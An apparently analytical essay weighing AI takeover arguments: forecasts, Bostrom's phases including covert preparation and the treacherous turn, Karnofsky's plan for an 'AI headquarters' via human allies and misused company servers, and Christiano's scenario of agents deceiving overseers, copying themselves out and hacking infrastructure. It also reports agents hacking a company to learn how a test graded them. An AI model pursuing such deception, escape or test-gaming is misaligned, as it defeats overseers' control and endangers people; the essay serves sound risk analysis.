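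The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could keep accelerating for long enough. He argued in 2024 that ideas get harder to find, that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement. In chess programs, for example, each multiplication of computing power by a given factor added roughly the same amount of playing strength. He concluded that predicting a sustained explosion requires much stronger evidence than its proponents had offered. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the automation start-up Mechanize, has similarly argued that AI research needs both researchers and computing power to run experiments, so many artificial researchers would soon be waiting for results.

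METR's findings are the best answer so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as saying that METR's staff observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is evidence against the view that the loop would stall at once. It is much weaker evidence against Thorstad's view, since a single year of faster progress at one company could be a burst that later fades. Cotra's third step even supports Thorstad's point about ideas, because it requires AI to keep adding more help just to maintain the present speed.

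The evidence is also narrow. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, but all three mostly covered programming and mathematics. Computers can check the answers in those fields, and companies had concentrated their training there. Anthropic's index, on which METR based its estimate, also covers well-specified tasks. If a superhuman researcher mainly needs taste, progress on checkable problems may make one seem closer than it is. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI testing, said he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's more open-ended tasks.

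It would also be a mistake to reject short timelines because of these doubts. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks some people have overreacted to METR's report (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Different dates for different milestones

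Other forecasts of AGI use quite different tests. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions on the subject, both written in 2020. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to do four things: pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder one requires a system to:

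- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to catch it out
- assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands, from written instructions
- average 90% on a wide set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

A superhuman AI researcher could transform AI research without being able to assemble a model car, as the harder test requires. A system could also pass both tests without being able to choose which experiment to run next. Late in 2025, a forecast that pooled questions from Metaculus and another site, Manifold, gave an even chance of AGI by 2030. Because the milestones differ, that forecast cannot confirm or contradict a predicted date for the superhuman researcher.

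In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. The organisers asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years, even though machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The researchers also gave very different answers when the organisers named a year and asked for a probability than when they named a probability and asked for a year. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most experts had not thought much about the question. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers answered before almost all the progress described here.

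| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus and Manifold, late 2025 | AGI, by several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | every task | 50% by 2047 |
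| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | every occupation | 50% by 2116 |

Much of the spread in the table comes from the middle column. Different uses of the word "superintelligence" add to it. Mowshowitz applies the word to AI that can take over AI research, a milestone the AI Futures Project places two steps below ASI. Someone who expects superintelligence by his definition in 2028 and someone who expects it by Google DeepMind's definition in 2035 may agree about everything that happens in between.

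Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasters. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same definition of an automated coder, but their median forecasts were 26 months apart. They disagreed about how fast AI was improving and how much to trust the model.

None of these milestones marks the point at which AI could take control. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until AI has a given ability, the time until people can no longer change the outcome, and the time until AI is visibly in charge.

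## Bostrom's account of how one superintelligence could take control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the most influential account of how an AI could use great ability to take control of the world. Bostrom assumes that the AI wants control, leaving its motives for a later chapter, and asks whether it would succeed. His answer depends as much on the AI's lead over everyone else as on its intelligence.

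### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom describes three ways in which a mind could greatly outperform people:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His example is a human brain copied into software. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. Bostrom imagines a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in 10 billion is an Einstein, 700,000 Einsteins would be alive there at once.
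- A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter. Elephants probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, but they can't use complex language or make long-term plans. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above elephants.

Each form suits different problems. A collective does well on work that it can divide up and check in pieces, such as building a space shuttle. Speed helps with long chains of steps that have to happen in order, although a very fast mind would see the outside world move in slow motion and would still have to wait for it. Bostrom thinks some problems need quality. He doubts that an office full of hack writers could have matched *In Search of Lost Time*, which one person wrote.

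He nevertheless treats the three forms as equivalent in the long run, because any of them could develop the technology to create the other two.

### Six superpowers

Bostrom doubts that we could predict what a superintelligence could do from a single score. If researchers found that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, they would learn very little, since it might be good only at IQ tests. He instead lists six strategically important tasks and says that a system has a "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of them.

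| Superpower | Skills | What it would give an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | designing and improving AI | greater intelligence |
| Strategizing | planning, forecasting, setting priorities | a way to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | understanding and persuading people | human helpers, release from confinement, influence over governments |
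| Hacking | finding and exploiting security flaws | computing power, money, escape, control of infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | designing new technologies | military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | intellectual work that people will pay for | wealth to buy influence, services and hardware |

A full superintelligence would have all six, but a weaker system might start with one and use it to get the rest. Intelligence amplification is the most direct route, because a system that can redesign its own mind can add whatever skills it lacks. A system that excelled at strategy but could not program might instead get human researchers to work on improving it.

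Bostrom is less sure about the others. He thinks a large group of human-like minds could be very productive and still poor at strategy. A specialised engineering AI might invent powerful technology without having any of the other superpowers, although he suspects that real engineering takes too many general skills for that. He also thought that building a machine with even one superpower would probably be as hard as building general intelligence. The models of 2026 are some evidence against this and make a narrow superpower look more plausible than it did in 2014, since AI has proved famous theorems while failing at Epoch's ordinary research tasks.

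However, none of these models has a superpower in Bostrom's sense, because he defines the word by comparison with everyone else. An AI has the technology research, intelligence amplification or economic productivity superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation in that area. To have the hacking superpower, it must be far better than the security experts it faces. At most one agent can therefore have a given superpower at any time, and if two rivals are equally capable, neither has it.

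Bostrom argues that a patient, unified agent with no intelligent opponents could eventually spread through much of the universe, even if it started with only present-day human abilities. He suggests that Stone Age people may already have had enough technology to survive the following 20,000 years. On this view, an AI would need most of its extra ability to overcome opposition, so the ability required for a takeover depends on how strong the defenders are.

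### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a big enough lead a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whoever has this advantage could use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or an AI.

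The definition describes a result but not the abilities that would produce it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists as open questions how intelligent an AI would need to be to gain such an advantage and whether it could do so through persuasion alone.

Whether anyone gets so far ahead depends on how fast AI improves. Bostrom writes:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

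- Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system.
- Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

In one of Bostrom's examples, people's efforts double an AI's ability every 18 months until the "crossover", when the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. The AI keeps getting easier to improve as its ability grows. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the AI is a thousand times as capable.

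Under the same formula, a small lead could become a large one. If a rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader is only about 26% more capable before the crossover. When the leader reaches 1,000 times its ability at the crossover, the rival has reached less than four times that level.

Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. Its result depends on recalcitrance continuing to fall, and believers in an intelligence explosion disagree with sceptics like Thorstad about whether it would. Bostrom thought an explosion likely but did not rule out a slow transition over decades, in which several projects would probably advance together.

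Bostrom also looked at how long the superpowers took to copy each other's technology in the twentieth century. The second country was about four years behind the first in building an atomic bomb, but only a month behind in putting a person into space. The gap was typically a few months to a few years. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, any of these gaps would leave the second project far behind. If it took a year, the second project might or might not be left far behind.

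An actor with a decisive advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to dominate the world, but it did not try to. Bostrom argues that an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back. People and states usually won't risk everything they have for a chance of getting much more. They are also unsure how a seizure of power would turn out, and conspirators have to fear one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 take over, 35 of the 60 could then exclude the other 25. A single AI with one set of goals would not have that problem, and with enough technological superiority it could win without losing much.

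People could also hold this advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how whoever controlled a superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme, or stage a "snap coup" against their own government. Someone might gain that control through a hidden backdoor in the system. Bostrom, though, worries mainly that the AI would turn against its makers as well as everyone else.

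### The phases of a takeover

Bostrom divides his scenario into four phases, each of which needs something different to be true.

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, at first with a lot of help. This presupposes that they can build such a system and that nobody stops them.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers and develops the other superpowers. This presupposes that a shortage of chips, data or experiments does not hold it up for long enough for others to catch up.
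3. **Covert preparation.** The AI hides its abilities and aims while it gathers resources. This presupposes that it has a motive, that its overseers cannot see through the deception, and that it can affect the outside world. Bostrom thinks a single pliable human helper would probably be enough for the last of these.
4. **Overt implementation.** The AI no longer needs secrecy and removes anything that could resist it. People might die in the attack or because the AI's construction projects destroy their habitat. This presupposes a decisive strategic advantage.

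Bostrom calls the move from hiding to open action the "treacherous turn". An AI that expected to lose if it acted openly would have a reason to cooperate until it was strong enough to win, so its good behaviour while weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details of any particular plan, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better one. This is reasonable for a much smarter opponent, but it makes his account hard to test, since showing that one plan would fail does not refute it. Describing a plan that might work also leaves open whether the AI would ever get far enough ahead to carry it out.

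### Premises in dispute

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, breaks the argument into steps. Machine intelligence is easy to improve, so an AI that works on itself undergoes an intelligence explosion. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, which it uses to determine humanity's fate. The argument also assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power, that one system pulls far ahead, and that the defenders do not improve at a similar rate.

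*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes that superintelligence would lead to dominance. Rivals only slightly less intelligent than the leader might be able to resist it, since a small lead is usually not decisive and there may be no single breakthrough that settles the contest. The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection when Bostrom's book came out. He regards intelligence as a large collection of separate mental skills with no one place to improve it, so a single project could not easily outpace the whole world.

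A more basic objection is that intelligence is not power. In *Better without AI*, Chapman points out that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Their power grew quickly only in the last few thousand, apparently because culture and technology accumulated and not because their brains improved. Bostrom agrees that accumulated knowledge was essential, but he thinks human intelligence allowed people to accumulate it. Chapman's history shows that intelligence can take a very long time to produce power, but it is weaker evidence about a system that starts with all of that knowledge.

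The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks political power comes mainly from authority and trust, which lead many people to cooperate with whoever has them. He points out that physicists do not run the world, and that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary markets, which he thinks is more likely than one AI outwitting the world.

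The Stalin example is a stronger objection to a loose definition of intelligence than to Legg and Hutter's, which averages an agent's success over a vast range of environments. Stalin was powerful in one environment, at the head of a state he had helped to build. But the example still shows that training AI to be good at coding and science does not automatically give it political skill or authority. A reader who replied to Patel's essay thought an AI could in principle learn to combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people.

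### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the objection furthest in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment and argue that human power has always come from tools and institutions as well as brains. People who use AI should therefore count among a superintelligence's competitors. An AI that is more capable than a person working alone may not be more capable than a team of people with AI tools.

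In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system. An AI needs permission, data, money and organisations willing to use it, and it cannot get these by improving its own design. This is also why they do not expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. Even useful technology can spread slowly. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks.

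Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will greatly outperform people at some tasks, such as chess, but think there are relatively few of these. They made two predictions that bear directly on Bostrom's superpowers. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. The second is that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to think evolution on the savannah brought human forecasting anywhere near the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology does not fix people's ability, since better data, training and AI tools also improve it.

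Even if the forecasting prediction turned out to be wrong, AI would not necessarily have the strategizing superpower, because forecasting an election is much easier than controlling what happens after it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that even if AI's impacts are gradual, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. Another difficulty is that the outside limits on AI are partly a matter of choice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these limits are there "and should be", and they present their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. Companies can remove a limit by giving an AI more access, and an AI that hacks into a system doesn't have to wait for the system's owner to adopt the AI.

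### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the link between intelligence and power in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book deals with the same objection that Narayanan and Kapoor raise, though it does not answer them directly. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as two skills, predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen result. They argue that people used these skills to make their own institutions and tools, and that a much more intelligent AI could likewise get resources that nobody had given it.

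An AI without a body could still act by paying, persuading or deceiving people. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from its company and gains money and human helpers before it is a full superintelligence. They do not mean the story to predict the details. People could be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, as a chess player can be when facing the strongest program.

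They also compare people facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs facing Spanish soldiers, whose guns they could not have foreseen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the same comparison for a country that alone has superintelligence. But the Spanish also had help from tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. The alliances support Patel's claim that power depends on getting others to cooperate, but they also show that a small group of newcomers can find allies among people who already have grievances.

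Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is strongest against the idea that an AI would be harmless as long as nobody gave it formal authority, and weaker on how much intelligence an AI would need to take control. Chess has fixed rules and equal starting positions, and even the best program loses if it begins with too few pieces. An AI that starts with little money or computing power, against opponents with a great deal of both, might need a very large advantage in skill. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have such an advantage, but they cannot calculate how large it would need to be.

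### The race in 2026

Bostrom's assumption that one system pulls far ahead looks weaker than it did in 2014. By November 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-3.

Two of his reasons for expecting a sudden jump are also weaker now. He imagined an AI that reached roughly human level before it had read much, then absorbed the Library of Congress within weeks and became superintelligent. Real models were trained on much of the internet long before they approached human level, so they already have most of that gain. Bostrom also thought that AI research required only a personal computer, which could let a small team surprise everyone. But OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 chips, and projects of that size are harder to hide and, as he pointed out, more expensive to scale up.

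A large lead could still emerge later. In Bostrom's model, rivals can be close together until the crossover and then move rapidly apart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, which might be a sign that the crossover is approaching. But METR also found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. Companies also keep their strongest models private, so outsiders cannot fully judge how close the race is.

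A close race also makes defenders more likely to keep up, because rival companies and governments have AI of similar ability. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that states might take preventive action against a rival that seemed about to gain a monopoly, so the leader could be attacked before its advantage became decisive. Even if good defensive AI exists, though, the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also delay better security in hospitals, power companies and air traffic control, and an attacker would only need to find places that had not yet adopted it.

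The assumption that intelligence brings power is harder to judge. The objections show that an AI also needs access and cooperation. But competing companies have a reason to provide both, because an AI that can spend money and run software is more useful than one that can only give advice. Rivals protect people only if their own AI systems remain under human control. If several of those systems were misaligned, they might stop one another from taking over without protecting people from any of them.

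## Whether many copies of human-level AI would be enough

In Bostrom's account, an AI takes control because it becomes far more intelligent than the people who oppose it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that so much intelligence is necessary. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AI systems no more capable than people could win by outnumbering them and gathering more resources.

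Karnofsky leaves aside the question of motive and asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that, "for some weird reason", work together to overthrow humanity. He considers humanity defeated only if the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, which excludes subtle manipulation. He compares the systems to a planet of highly skilled people, about as numerous as humanity and multiplying fast, who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

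### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Training an AI takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so once a company has trained its first human-level system, it can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many by adapting figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing future AI would need, based partly on the human brain. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations (single additions or multiplications) and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second.

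10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, each able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought the number would quickly grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies on the hardware they had.

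His training figure is far higher than today's models need. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 operations. With 10^26 operations, the same calculation gives a population 10,000 times smaller.

10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 seconds, or about 30,000 years

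The copies would not need to sleep, so in a year they could work as many hours as about 130,000 people in full-time jobs. Google employs more people than that, and a workforce of that size would be no match for humanity.

The smaller number is not very reassuring, because if 10^26 operations were enough to train a human-level AI, many more companies could afford to build one, and sooner. Karnofsky's method counts only the computing power used for training, so it gives a smaller population when such an AI is easier to create.

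### How many copies existing computers could run

Neither figure measures how many copies companies could really run, partly because 10^14 operations per second is an estimate for a brain, and Karnofsky chose a value ten times lower than the central one in Cotra's report. The computation a language model needs depends on its size and speed. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites the *AI 2027* team's estimate that people work at about 13 tokens per second. A model that used 100 billion parameters at a time would need 2.6 × 10^12 operations per second to match that speed, about a fortieth of the brain estimate.

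In an experiment mentioned in the same discussion, Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each automated AI researcher. At Anthropic's public prices, that pays for at most a million tokens. A person working at 13 tokens per second would need 2.7 eight-hour days to get through that many, so one automated researcher might count as a single copy or as up to 20 people. Running 30,000 of them all year at $22 an hour would cost about $5.8 billion, which a large AI company could afford. Running 300 million would cost $58 trillion, or roughly half of the world's economic output.

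The other reason is that companies have far more computing power for running models than one training run uses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips, called TPUs, equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, 2 million of them could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 14 hours, then run copies of the model for the rest of the year.

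| Computing power | Copies at the brain estimate | Copies at a fortieth of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 operations over a year | 300 million | 12 billion |
| 10^26 operations over a year | 30,000 | 1.2 million |
| 2 million H100s at full speed | 20 million | 770 million |

The bottom row overstates what anyone could do today, since chips rarely run at full speed and most are already busy. Epoch's estimates in *AI scaling* suggest that demand for running models is growing much faster than the supply of computing power. No single company has all the chips, either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the share is probably under half even with Google's and Meta's AI labs included, though it may grow a lot within a few years.

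Companies could probably run millions of copies of a human-level AI soon after building one. They have not yet built one in Karnofsky's sense, because today's best models cannot reliably do everything a remote worker can. On this evidence, the limited abilities of each copy are a bigger obstacle than the number of copies companies could run.

### From a large population to a takeover

People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky admits that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks the AI systems would need only a modest amount of property that was safe from shutdown. He calls such a place an "AI headquarters" and suggests several ways to get one:

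- Human allies could rent servers and buy land under their own names. The AI systems might recruit them with money, lies or threats, or with an honest promise of better treatment after a takeover.
- Copies inside a company could exploit security flaws to make it look as though they were doing their jobs while they used the company's servers for themselves.
- If AI already operated many drones and other weapons, it could defend some territory or strike a deal with a government.

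The copies could make money, recruit more people and develop weapons from a headquarters. Humans would officially own the site, so the authorities might not notice the danger for some time. By the time they did, the headquarters might be armed well enough to deter an attack, as many small countries are.

Karnofsky expects the AI systems to behave well most of the time until then, just as people planning a revolution usually wait until enough of them can act together rather than launch isolated attacks that are bound to fail. Developers would probably catch some systems stealing or lying, but he doubts that scattered incidents would make the whole world stop using AI.

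Keeping the number of copies small might not help either. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny share of the world's computers, the rest would be what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder", because an escaped AI could spread to them. A single escaped AI could hack a few servers, find human helpers and pay them to rent more. To outsiders, the operation might look like an ordinary investment firm renting computers.

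This second scenario needs a much more capable AI than the first, because a single copy has to escape and build a business before it has many other copies to help it. "Human-level" is therefore a loose description. Most people could not break into a well-defended company, and Karnofsky compares the copies to unusually well-paid workers such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. That level of ability is closer to METR's expert-level definition of AGI than to Google DeepMind's, which is based on the median human.

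### Christiano's two probabilities

Paul Christiano made a more urgent version of the argument in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He previously led alignment research at OpenAI and headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board when he gave the interview, but he spoke as a private citizen.

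Christiano gave two figures, which are easy to confuse:

- There is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development continues on its current course without slowing. Patel's summary describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government.
- The risk that AI takes over within the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This is a rough size, and it allows for the possibility that developers slow down.

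The first figure is about what AI could do, and the second is about what it would actually do. They also rest on different assumptions about whether developers slow down, so we can't simply divide one by the other to conclude that a superintelligence has about a 30% chance of taking over. Christiano also said the takeover risk is "significantly more" than 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions. The one-in-three figure fits better with this higher risk, and together they imply that a superintelligence built in a rush would have well over a 30% chance of taking over within the same year.

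Four days before the interview appeared, Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* on a lecture series Christiano was giving in Toronto. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, but his definition does not require that. He put the risk of a takeover over three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

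Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that two developments changed his view. Systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and METR had found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Both are good evidence that AI is getting better at research, but much weaker evidence that it could overthrow a government, a task without clear rules or a proof checker.

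Christiano's timing is new, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described almost the same dangers ten years earlier.

### Christiano's scenario

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises the scenario Christiano described to Patel. The scenario has four stages, each requiring a different ability.

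1. A swarm of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of that company. The agents need to coordinate with one another and deceive the staff who oversee them.
2. The swarm copies itself to computers outside the company. This takes hacking skill and the ability to set up and run its own software elsewhere.
3. Billions of copies with superhuman abilities take control of the infrastructure of the internet. They need to hack many different systems at once and find enough computing power to run on.
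4. The copies overthrow the US government. They need strategy and persuasion, along with some way to defeat the armed forces or keep them from acting.

The first two stages have a small precedent. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. The agents did not take over OpenAI or run themselves independently, so the precedent covers only part of each stage.

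The third stage depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. At Karnofsky's brain-based estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a billion copies would need at least 100 million H100s, or 50 times the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. If each copy needed a fortieth as much computing power, a billion would need only about 2.6 million H100s. "Billions of copies" is therefore possible only if superhuman AI needs much less computing power than the brain-based estimate suggests, or if the copies can seize a large share of the world's chips.

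Christiano also describes a different kind of AI than Karnofsky does. He expects enormous numbers of systems that are "much better than humans at almost everything", so his scenario might be right even if human-level copies could never win.

### Copies share the same flaws

A million copies of one model are less diverse than a million people. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined up to five companies each running a million copies of their few best models, with "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

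This makes the copies worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a serious error in a plan. If ten reviewers err independently, the chance that they all miss it is about one in 10 million, but if they share the same blind spot, it is still 20%. In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty experiment for a discovery, and thousands more copies might have agreed with it.

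Defenders could exploit the similarity between copies. A trap that catches one copy would probably catch many others, and a method that detects one copy's deception might work on all of them. If the people running a swarm's servers learned to recognise its software, they could search for every copy at once.

Copies can partly overcome their shared weaknesses by working from different instructions, taking opposing sides in an argument, checking their plans against real results or using models from several companies. These methods work best when feedback is quick and clear, as it is when a program either gets into a computer or fails to. They work less well for a coup, because the copies could not rehearse one realistically and might get only one attempt.

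Similarity would also help copies conspire. The human plotters in Bostrom's example had to fear one another, whereas copies with the same goals would have less reason to. Kokotajlo's own concern was that a few minds with the wrong values could direct everything. However, copies with the same goals may not cooperate. Two copies that each want power for themselves are rivals, and copies with different tasks may receive different information and reach different conclusions. In the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, some agents cheated while others tried to report them. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends heavily on his assumption that the copies would all work together. He offers little evidence for this assumption beyond pointing out that they could easily communicate, for instance by email.

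### Armed force stays in human hands

A coup usually needs soldiers. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026), a former company commander in the US military, accepts that agents that escape and hack are a serious concern but doubts that they could go on to gain military power. He published the essay in October, before Christiano's interview, in response to similar scenarios from Cotra and others.

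Steckler was once responsible for about $400 million of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The US military has more than 2 million troops and about 750 foreign bases, and most of its equipment is physically secured, offline and useless without a crew. Its "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and run narrow software instead of general-purpose models. Even the larger attack drones need people to load them onto catapults.

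He also doubts that rivalry with other countries would make the military hand its weapons over to AI quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Steckler thinks AI could get round this by taking over existing weapons, building its own, or persuading or threatening military leaders into not fighting. He accepts that AI could overcome any single obstacle but argues that a takeover needs many unlikely things to happen together. For example, five independent steps with a 50% chance each would all succeed only about 3% of the time.

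This calculation depends on the steps being independent, which they probably are not. An AI capable enough to deceive its developers and seize their company would also be better than most at deceiving generals. Alternative routes also raise the total probability. If each of Steckler's three ways had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 27% chance that at least one succeeded. Neither calculation estimates the real risk, but they show why multiplying small probabilities does not establish how large that risk is.

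Steckler's evidence is strongest against the first way, in which AI takes over existing weapons, and does much less to rule out the third. In one of his Toronto lectures, covered in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano argued that an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government or company abusing AI. Soldiers might be just as unsure whom to fight, even though a helicopter with a human crew is hard to hack.

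Confusion can delay a response, but it does not make anyone obey the AI. A successful coup also needs people to carry out the new rulers' orders. An AI would have to keep winning that cooperation for months or years, while people learned more about what had happened.

### AI's dependence on factories and workers

An AI also needs people to keep it running. Its servers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which depend on human workers in power stations, mines and factories. An AI that killed most of humanity before it had robots to do this work would soon lose power and be unable to replace its chips as they failed.

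Robots are still far from being able to do all of these jobs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to make robots do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Running a chip factory requires far more than simple physical tasks, and someone would also have to build the robots.

Karnofsky answers that AI can get people to do the physical work. Allies could buy land and machinery, and workers who knew nothing of the plan could build robots with hidden back doors. Factory workers often don't know who ultimately owns the company that pays them, so an AI with money might not need to lie to them.

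Dictators also depend on other people to grow food and repair power lines, yet they can stay in control for decades. Dependence on human labour makes AI unlikely to cause human extinction deliberately early on, but it doesn't rule out a takeover in Christiano's sense, in which people survive and AI is in control. It does give people some bargaining power. Workers who understood the situation could refuse to maintain the data centres, and a government that still controlled the power supply could cut off their electricity, although that would also stop hospitals, banks and other services that had come to rely on AI.

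This protection weakens as AI automates more physical work. Companies are trying to automate that work for commercial reasons, so people might remove the protection themselves while an AI waited.

### Help from other AI

Defenders would have AI as well. No single company has most of the world's AI computing power, so a swarm that controlled one developer would start with only a fraction of the total. Rivals could use their own models to find the swarm's copies, repair security flaws and warn the public.

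Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between countries or companies doesn't help if the AI systems on all sides cooperate against people. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humanity. His conclusion follows from the assumption that they cooperate, but that assumption is very demanding. Models from different companies would need compatible goals, a way to trust one another and a belief that rebellion was likely to succeed. If even one capable model reported the plan, the others would lose the advantage of surprise.

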